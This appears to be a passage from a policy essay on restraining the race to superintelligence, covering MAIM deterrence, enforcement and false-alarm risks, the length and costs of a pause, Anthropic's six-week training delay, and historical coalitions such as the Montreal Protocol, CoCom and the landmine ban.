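Some strategists think threats could restrain the race without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, because those rivals will fear conquest if the state controls the AI and destruction if it does not. Knowing this should deter every state from trying.

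Rival states would start with spying and covert interference in training runs, and could then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres or power supplies. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, so agreeing on warnings and gradual steps beforehand would be safer. They expect the same pressure to make governments accept inspections. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher also think mutual sabotage may be the default, but they think it can be stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's work.

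Several critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from RAND, point out that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose that stopping is worth 0 and success is worth G. Sabotage works with probability m, and costs the victim L on top of the lost project. Racing is then worth

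(1 − m)G − mL

If L is zero, a state does better by racing whenever sabotage might fail. If sabotage works 90% of the time, L must be more than about 1.1 to deter the state when G is 10, and more than about 11 when G is 100. Deterring a state from pursuing a large prize therefore requires punishment well beyond the loss of its project, and the attacker has to accept a greater risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow a determined racer and force it to spend money on defences. This is a good reason to expect delay, but MAIM was supposed to deter states from racing at all.

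It is also difficult to decide what should trigger a strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to see than the plan assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without precise limits. The United States, for instance, has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response. But a vague threat works best against an act that both sides would recognise, such as blacking out a country. Automated research is arriving gradually, as it has at Anthropic, so a rival watching it spread would have no obvious moment to strike.

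Better security could also make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But a project with weak defences against rival governments is also poorly protected from thieves and terrorists.

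In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence worked in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. He also doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without nuclear weapons. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, and recommends that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favours making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. These proposals would make war less likely but would not stop anyone from building an uncontrollable system.

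Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates the odds that MAIM would work on the United States in three steps: a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down in response. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that MAIM works only if all three things happen. Delaney adds that the arrangement could last for years only if the two sides could verify each other's restraint, which would require many of the same mechanisms as a treaty.

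### Could enforcement start a war?

A plan to bomb data centres could start a nuclear war. MIRI replies that the agreement is meant to avert military conflict, because states that understood the danger might attack one another even without a treaty. Inspections and a dispute procedure would give them alternatives to try before attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that critics of MAIM blame it for dangers that come from the AI race itself.

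The argument for authorising attacks on foreign data centres is convincing only if leaders believe that superintelligence threatens their survival. Without that belief, a government has no reason to launch such an attack, and a treaty that authorised one would add a risk of war. Even governments that share the fear could reasonably disagree about how much risk of nuclear war to accept to reduce the threat from superintelligence.

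False alarms are a serious danger under either system. Suppose there is a 1% chance in a given year that a rival has a secret project. Intelligence agencies would detect a real project 90% of the time, but would wrongly report one 5% of the time when none existed. When they raised an alarm, the chance that the project was real would be

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

A government that attacked on that evidence would usually be attacking an innocent country. If an independent inspection with the same error rates also found a violation, the chance that the country had broken the treaty would rise to about 77%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is so dangerous that the MIRI agreement lets either leading power veto an inspection.

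Article XII also asks members not to treat a justified strike as provocation or retaliate for it. A small country might comply because it had no choice, but a nuclear power whose data centres had been struck would be under heavy pressure to respond despite the treaty. The threat of force is therefore credible against a weak state with a few thousand chips, but much less so against the United States, China or Russia.

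Military planners could reduce the danger somewhat. Delaney suggests building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a wider war. Chips that stopped working without a current licence would be safer still, because members could enforce the treaty by refusing to renew the licence. But today's chips are not secure enough for that.

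If the United States or China cheated, the more realistic penalty would be that the other resumed its own programme. MIRI likewise warns that members may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are not sure they can stop a state from rushing to build superintelligence. The threat could deter cheating if the violator needed a long time to finish and its rival could catch up, but it would offer little protection if the violator was only weeks from success.

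## How long the limits would last, and what they would cost

Governments that agreed to stop developing superintelligence would also have to agree on when to start again. Proposals range from weeks to decades. Anthropic has delayed one training run by six weeks, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors would spread development over about a decade. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short.

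The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. According to Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues would prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how much time researchers will need, and leaders could always end the halt early. They add that governments would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power even if alignment turned out to be easy.

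A pause could be much shorter if AI did the alignment research, but Scher and colleagues doubt this would work. The first AGIs might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the AI doing the work, or get useful results from one they did not trust. Anthropic's figures show that AI has become much better at research since Scher and colleagues wrote this in 2025. But researchers would still have to judge whether a proposed solution was right, and a mistake could be fatal.

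### When the limits would end

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the limits, though they leave the details open:

- alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving the problems they take on
- experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls exist on the misuse and spread of AI
- a globally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously

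Nobody can measure expert consensus as precisely as an inspector can count chips. The agreement's Executive Council would decide whether to lift the ban, and the United States and China would each have a veto. Either country could therefore keep the ban in place indefinitely, and the two together could lift it against the advice of every scientist and every other member. MIRI's list also omits public support, which the Future of Life Institute's statement includes as a condition. Negotiators could make a premature decision harder by requiring an independent scientific panel to publish its findings before any vote.

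The conditions only partly answer Dean Ball's objection that someone has to build a superintelligence to prove it safe. Researchers would test their safety methods on models no stronger than the treaty allowed, and those methods might fail on stronger ones. The monitored project would still have to build a superintelligence to find out, and that project looks a lot like the official institution Ball fears.

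A treaty could instead run for a fixed term. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began that way, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. States would find a fixed-term treaty easier to sign, but one reluctant power could end the ban by refusing to renew it. A long halt would also need unusually lasting political support. The INF Treaty lasted about three decades, and a halt of 30 years would have to last through at least four American presidencies.

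Leaders might also want to end a halt before anyone had met the conditions. Scher and colleagues expect that governments may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of building superintelligence themselves. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if the parties lift the ban now, r′ the chance if they lift it a year later, and h the chance that a secret project causes a catastrophe in the meantime. Waiting another year reduces the total risk when

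r − r′ > h(1 − r′)

Suppose that r starts at 25%, Amodei's highest estimate, and that research halves it every ten years. If h is 1%, waiting stops being worthwhile after about nine years, when the risk of lifting the ban has fallen to 13%. If better inspections reduce h to 0.2%, waiting is worthwhile for about 31 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a halt lasting decades makes sense only if the parties are very good at catching cheats.

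### What the United States could gain by slowing down alone

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Estimates of the present gap range from three months to a year. Raschka's comparison of released models in December 2026 put the gap at about three months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead.

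*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal if American companies halted. A halt may therefore gain more time than the current gap between American and Chinese models. China would also still have to get from today's best models to superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that would take.

The United States would lose less of its lead under a slowdown than under a halt. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could give up about 70% of its research computing and still keep pace. If China put half its computing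 into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else.

Racing also causes setbacks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace might avoid some of these delays. But this argument depends on export controls continuing to work and on American companies protecting their models from theft, which Parrack says they are not on track to do.

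### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights first. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

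One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that if the company were lying so publicly, an employee would probably expose it. Independent audits of how AI companies use their chips would help settle such questions.

The delay will probably do little to slow AI down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated its effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the median result, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

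The figure is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research. During the six weeks, its staff and existing models can keep looking for better algorithms, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given if it had been ready sooner. If the new model would have made research 6% faster than the current one does, six weeks without it would set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

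This estimate measures only the delay. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the decision could still be worthwhile.

Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it for research on making AI more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60–90 days. Such a rule slows progress more than delaying a single training run does, because the delays accumulate with each new model. They still add up to only a few months, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

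In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable. In their example, a company spends 64% on this and 19% on serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year. By Parrack's figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so a cut from 64% to 15% would about halve research speed.

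| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
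| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Still, by these estimates, none of the measures Anthropic has adopted comes close to providing the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap, which slows research immediately, with waiting periods, whose benefits last longer.

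Critics who want a full stop think Anthropic's steps are too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland calls the steps useful but wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, the United States would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

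Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts the claim about risk without arguing for it. If developers cannot make the risks very small, neither the benefits nor the rivalry with China is a good reason to continue. Amodei himself says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

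### The overhang problem

If companies keep buying chips and inventing better algorithms during a pause on training large models, the first training run afterwards could produce a sudden jump in ability. Researchers call this an overhang. To avoid it, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would restrict the use of a new model but let the company go on training the next one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers to adjust the speed of progress as the risks change.

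The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. The table shows a five-year pause, assuming that each year, unless a treaty prevented it, the world's stock of AI chips would double and algorithms would become three times as efficient. The growth rate for chips is invented, and the rate for algorithms is the older estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

| What the treaty stops | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Combined growth |
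|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 32 times | 243 times | About 7,800 times |
| Training and chip production | None | 243 times | 243 times |
| Training and algorithm research | 32 times | None | 32 times |
| All three | None | None | None |

The first row is somewhat exaggerated, because some algorithms can't improve without large experiments. But a pause on large training runs alone could clearly end in a dangerous leap, which is another reason to restrict research too.

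The MIRI agreement would address only part of the problem, because it restricts research but lets factories keep making AI chips. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which governments would shut down existing chips and the factories that make them, but chose the milder one so that people could keep using today's AI. Under the stricter version, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Capping chip production would be a compromise, though it would make permitted AI services scarcer and more expensive.

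The parties could also raise the limits in small steps when the halt ended, testing each generation of models before allowing a larger one. This would prevent a sudden jump only if every party kept to the schedule. After a long halt, a state that broke away could use all the chips and ideas that had accumulated.

### Lost cures and lost growth

The strongest moral objection to a long halt is that people would die of diseases that AI could have helped cure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, but if his forecast is even roughly right, delay would do great harm.

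About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, and a halt delayed this by as long as the halt lasted, a one-year halt would result in 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 82 million deaths. A one-year halt would therefore prevent more deaths than it added if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A five-year halt would have to reduce it by 1.8 points, and a 30-year halt by 11.

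On this measure, anyone who takes the danger seriously can easily justify a short pause, but to justify a halt of decades, they must believe that the risk is well above 10% and that waiting would remove much of it. Counting future generations would make a long halt much easier to defend, because extinction would also prevent them from being born.

The actual loss to medicine should be smaller than this, because the MIRI agreement exempts existing models and medical AI. Nobody knows how many cures would need a more general system.

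The economic loss would also grow the longer the limits lasted. If advanced AI raised the world's annual growth from 3% to 5%, a five-year delay would leave the economy about 9% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and a 30-year delay would leave it 44% smaller. These growth rates are only illustrative, and an economy that AI destabilised might not grow faster at all.

### Losses to investors

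Investors have far more to lose from a ban on superintelligence than the chemical industry had from the Montreal Protocol. Scher noted in 2025 that the market for chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals the protocol restricted, was worth about $10 billion around the time of the treaty, while NVIDIA alone was worth $4 trillion. Comparing the size of a market with a company's stock market value exaggerates the gap between the industries. Scher guesses that the AI industry is roughly 30 times as large as the chlorofluorocarbon industry was.

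A brief delay does not seem to worry shareholders. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. But this is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a ban, because a six-week delay leaves a company's long-term prospects intact, while a halt of decades would rule out the far more powerful models that investors are paying for.

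Governments would bear some of the cost too. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues mention this as a possible way to bring chips into monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips under the MIRI agreement, but they might still demand payment if they could no longer use them as they had intended.

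### Who would hold the power

Officials who track chips, read training code and keep lists of researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. They argue that the present race threatens freedom more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with very little public oversight.

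Their argument works only if someone can control a superintelligence. If nobody can, the race won't concentrate power in human hands, and the reason for a halt is survival. The figure of one to ten people is also a guess, since a government might seize the system, though that would only move the power to a different small group.

During a halt, an international body would be much less powerful than the owner of a superintelligence. The technical body MIRI proposes would have inspectors and a register of chips, but no army or superintelligence. National governments would do most of the surveillance, so the danger of abuse would be greatest in countries where courts and journalists could not restrain the government.

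A long halt would also protect the companies that are ahead today. They could go on selling models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while the treaty would forbid newcomers from training anything as large. Governments might have to regulate prices or make the leading companies license their models to competitors.

The danger from a global body would grow once the parties began to lift the ban. If only the monitored project could build superintelligence, whoever directed it could gain the same overwhelming power that Scher and colleagues fear a company would have. Under their draft, the United States and China could control the project without giving any other country a vote. The council can admit more members, but other governments would have much more influence over its membership before joining the agreement than after the two powers were close to building superintelligence.

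## How small groups of states have bound others

A small group of states can start an agreement to limit a technology without the most powerful states. Its members adopt the limit themselves, then try to bring in other countries or restrain those that stay out. States have tried this with ozone-destroying chemicals, strategic technology, nuclear equipment, smuggled missile parts, landmines and nuclear weapons. Economic theory predicts that such groups will stay small unless they can put non-members at a disadvantage.

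### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

A country that cuts its pollution bears the whole cost, but every country shares the benefit, so each would like the others to do the cutting. Economists call this free-riding. No court can make a sovereign state join a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer staying to leaving. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Scott Barrett (1998) calls such a treaty self-enforcing and works out how many members it can have.

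In Barrett's model, z countries cooperate and the rest do nothing. Each country outside the agreement gets bz, and each member gets dz − c, where c is the cost of cooperating. In one example there are five countries, b and d are both 3, and c is 4.

| Countries cooperating | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

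The five countries together do best if they all cooperate and get 11 each, but a member that left would get 12. A second could then leave and get 9 instead of 8, and a third could get 6 instead of 5. The departures stop when two members remain, because if one of them left, the other would lose by cooperating alone. It would then stop too, and everyone would get nothing.

In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above c/d, however many countries there are. With 150 countries and the same values, only two would join, although full cooperation would be worth 446 to each country. In another of Barrett's examples, b and d are 1 and c is 149, so all 150 countries join, but each gains only 1. A self-enforcing treaty can therefore attract every country when there is little to gain, but only a few when there is much to gain.

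Members can punish a deserter only by giving up cooperation themselves. If cooperation is very valuable, they would rather continue without the deserter than lose its benefits, and the deserter knows this.

In the five-country example, a country that joins a group ends up 1 worse off than if it had stayed outside, so any penalty on outsiders above 1 would lead it to join. All five would then join and get 11 each, and no country would face the penalty. But outsiders have to believe that the members would impose it.

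### A club with a tariff

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that would charge at least an agreed price for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He was looking for a penalty that members would want to impose. Most sanctions hurt both sides, but a small tariff can benefit a large importer because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers.

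Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model with 15 countries and regions. With no tariff, none of them joined. Even when he started with the countries that had accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the coalition collapsed in every simulation.

In one worked example, the carbon price is $25 a ton, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

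| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend $11.9 billion on cutting emissions if it joined, and avoid $10.7 billion of climate damage. If it stayed out, it would spend only $0.3 billion and still avoid $7.3 billion of damage, mostly because other countries cut their emissions. The 4% tariff would cost it $15.6 billion if it stayed out. If it joined, it would gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. That income would shrink as more countries joined, but even without it the United States would be $7.4 billion better off joining than staying out.

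At carbon prices of up to $25, tariffs of 2% or more bring in all or nearly all of the regions. At $50, a 5% tariff achieves over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, the club mostly fails, even with tariffs close to 10%. Quadrupling the carbon price in the model makes emission cuts four times as deep and about 16 times as expensive. If the damage from each ton is also four times as high, the American loss from joining without a tariff grows from $8 billion to about $130 billion, while the 4% tariff is still worth only about $52 billion. With medium tariffs, a club aiming for $100 cuts emissions less than one aiming for $50, because so few countries join it.

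Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to forbid them from doing so. A great power might retaliate anyway. When the United States raised tariffs on China in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, and American manufacturers soon ran short of them.

### Trade measures: the Montreal Protocol

The real agreement closest to Nordhaus's club is the Montreal Protocol, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These chemicals were widely used, and the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) cites an estimate that the United States alone had more than $128 billion of equipment that relied on CFCs.

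To take effect, the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) needed at least 11 ratifications, from members that together had accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those substances in 1986. It took effect on 1 January 1989 for 23 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain, France and West Germany.

Members had a year to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members. From 1993, a country that exported them to non-members had to count those sales as its own consumption, which gave it a reason to press its customers to join. A later version, UNEP's *Article 4*, banned such exports. A non-member that proved it was obeying the limits could be exempt from the trade bans, but a member that refused new limits on a particular chemical would count as a non-member for that chemical.

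Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* points out. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. Countries believed the threat because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without a ban, factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold the chemicals back to members.

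Poorer countries also needed a reward for joining. The treaty gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay for poorer countries' switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 richer members had paid in $2.27 billion, a small sum compared with the value of the equipment at stake. The treaty had 163 members by 1997, and the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* dates universal membership to 2009.

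Conditions for the Montreal Protocol were unusually good. Barrett argues that the benefits so far exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country did. Rabe (2026) says some big American companies were patenting replacements and stood to gain from a worldwide switch. DuPont, the largest American producer, said in 1986 that it could be selling alternatives within about five years if the incentives were right.

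However, the replacements were not all fully developed before the treaty. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, finds that the treaty itself increased research on them. A limit can therefore reduce the cost of complying with it, although the negotiators could not have known by how much.

Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol did not end cheating. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) says the reviews that followed identified a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions. Scientists could detect the violation because the gas was measurable in the air thousands of kilometres away. The ozone layer could also survive a few years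 of delay.

The founders of the Montreal Protocol were a minority of the world's states but used most of the chemicals it restricted. The protocol is therefore good evidence that the main users and producers of something can bring in everyone else. It is much weaker evidence on whether smaller countries could bring in the main producers.

### Control of supply: CoCom

A group of states that makes something others need can refuse to sell it, whether or not the others accept the group's rules. In 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty and met discreetly in Paris. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and advanced civilian goods to restrict, and any member could veto an exception. CoCom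 eventually had 17 members, including Japan, West Germany and Australia.

The United States used its money and technology to widen CoCom's reach. Under a 1951 law, countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid. Switzerland, though neutral, quietly agreed that year to limit such sales. American rules also applied to American parts and technology abroad, so a Swedish or Austrian company that resold them to the Soviet Union could lose its own supply.

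CoCom slowed Soviet technology, though it is hard to say by how much. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and the first copies appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the originals. Central planning also contributed to the delay, and Soviet spies obtained a great deal of Western equipment despite the controls. The Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and the missiles to deliver them.

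The members disagreed about how much trade to give up. They applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union during the Korean War, but Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and others followed. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian partner secretly sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. American officials said the machines helped the Soviets make quieter submarine propellers. Congress retaliated in 1988 by barring Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years.

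CoCom closed in 1994 because its members no longer had a common enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia. It is much weaker than CoCom because each government decides for itself what to export, and the others cannot veto a sale.

### Control of supply: the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, Canada, the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union began meeting in London to agree on rules for nuclear exports. France could take part in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group even though it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Soviet participation mattered even more, because it meant buyers could not simply turn to the rival superpower.

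The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first guidelines in 1978, then held no full meetings until 1991. The discovery of Iraq's secret bomb programme, which had used Western equipment, led the group to tighten its rules in 1992. It added goods with both civilian and nuclear uses to its controls and required most buyers to accept international inspections of all their nuclear facilities. China joined in 2004, and the group now has 48 members.

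Staying outside the NPT left India short of uranium, and by 2008 its reactors were running at roughly half their capacity. India still tested five more devices in 1998 and kept its arsenal. Pakistan also got the bomb, using centrifuge designs stolen from a plant in the Netherlands and parts bought from European companies. The early guidelines concentrated on complete plants and missed many of the components.

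In 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States, which wanted a partner against China and a market for its reactors. China has since built reactors in Pakistan, claiming that it made the deal before joining the group. Supplier groups always risk such exceptions because their members include the companies and governments that would profit from a sale.

### Joint interdiction: the Proliferation Security Initiative

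States can also stop forbidden goods on their way to a buyer. In December 2002 a Spanish warship boarded a freighter near Yemen and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. The boarding was legal because the ship flew no flag, but no law prohibited Yemen from buying missiles, so the United States let the cargo go.

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Its 11 founders were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Portugal, the Netherlands, Poland, Japan and Australia. They promised to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related equipment, to share intelligence, and to hold joint exercises. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or budget. A government can join by endorsing a short statement of principles, and more than 100 have done so, including Russia.

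The statement gives members no new powers at sea. A warship usually needs permission to board a vessel from the country where it is registered, so that country's consent can be more useful than another navy's help. The United States therefore signed boarding agreements with 11 countries, including Panama and Liberia, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships. Under the Liberian agreement, the United States may assume it has permission if Liberia does not answer within two hours.

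In October 2003 Germany and Italy diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, which was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear programme two months later. Some American officials credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, but others said the operation had begun separately, and Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March.

In 2011 an American destroyer approached a North Korean freighter that officials suspected of taking missile technology to Myanmar. Belize, where the ship was registered, gave permission for a search. The crew refused to let anyone board, but the ship turned around and went home.

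China, India and Indonesia have not joined. Interdiction also requires good intelligence about a particular cargo, and it cannot stop goods that travel overland between two willing governments or designs sent over the internet.

### Norms: the landmine ban

Some coalitions have no important product to withhold, so they rely on making a weapon shameful. By the mid-1990s, anti-personnel mines were killing and injuring thousands of civilians a year. UN talks, which required consensus, had produced only modest restrictions. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised 50 governments at a conference in Ottawa by inviting them to return in just over a year to sign a complete ban.

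Canada, Norway, Austria, Belgium, South Africa and several other countries led the Ottawa Process, which produced the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. They worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. States that wanted a ban wrote the text and could outvote those that did not. The United States asked for a delay and an exception for Korea, and refused to sign when the others turned it down. In December 1997, 122 governments signed. The treaty took effect in March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification, and later had about 165 members.

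Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines. The treaty also had some effect on countries that did not join. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and the number of countries making them fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. The United States never joined, but it is known to have used only one such mine between 1991 and 2022, in Afghanistan. In 2014 it adopted most of the treaty's rules everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. The treaty strengthened American restraint that had begun with a ban on exports in 1992.

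Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed outside the Mine Ban Treaty, and Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. The United States began sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member, in late 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a member at war cannot leave until the war ends. Norway, which also borders Russia, remained a member.

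The five states that left are a small share of the membership, but they include several of the members most likely to need mines. Many of the remaining members had given up a weapon they did not expect to use.

### Norms: the nuclear weapons ban

Campaigners tried the same method with nuclear weapons. Austria, Mexico, Brazil, South Africa, Ireland and Nigeria led the effort at the United Nations, and 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. It forbids members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another country station them on their territory. It took effect in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it, and had 74 members by late 2025.

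None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has joined it. The United States, Britain and France said that year that they did not intend ever to join. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations, and it voted against the text. Nearly all the treaty's members had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the new treaty added little to their obligations.

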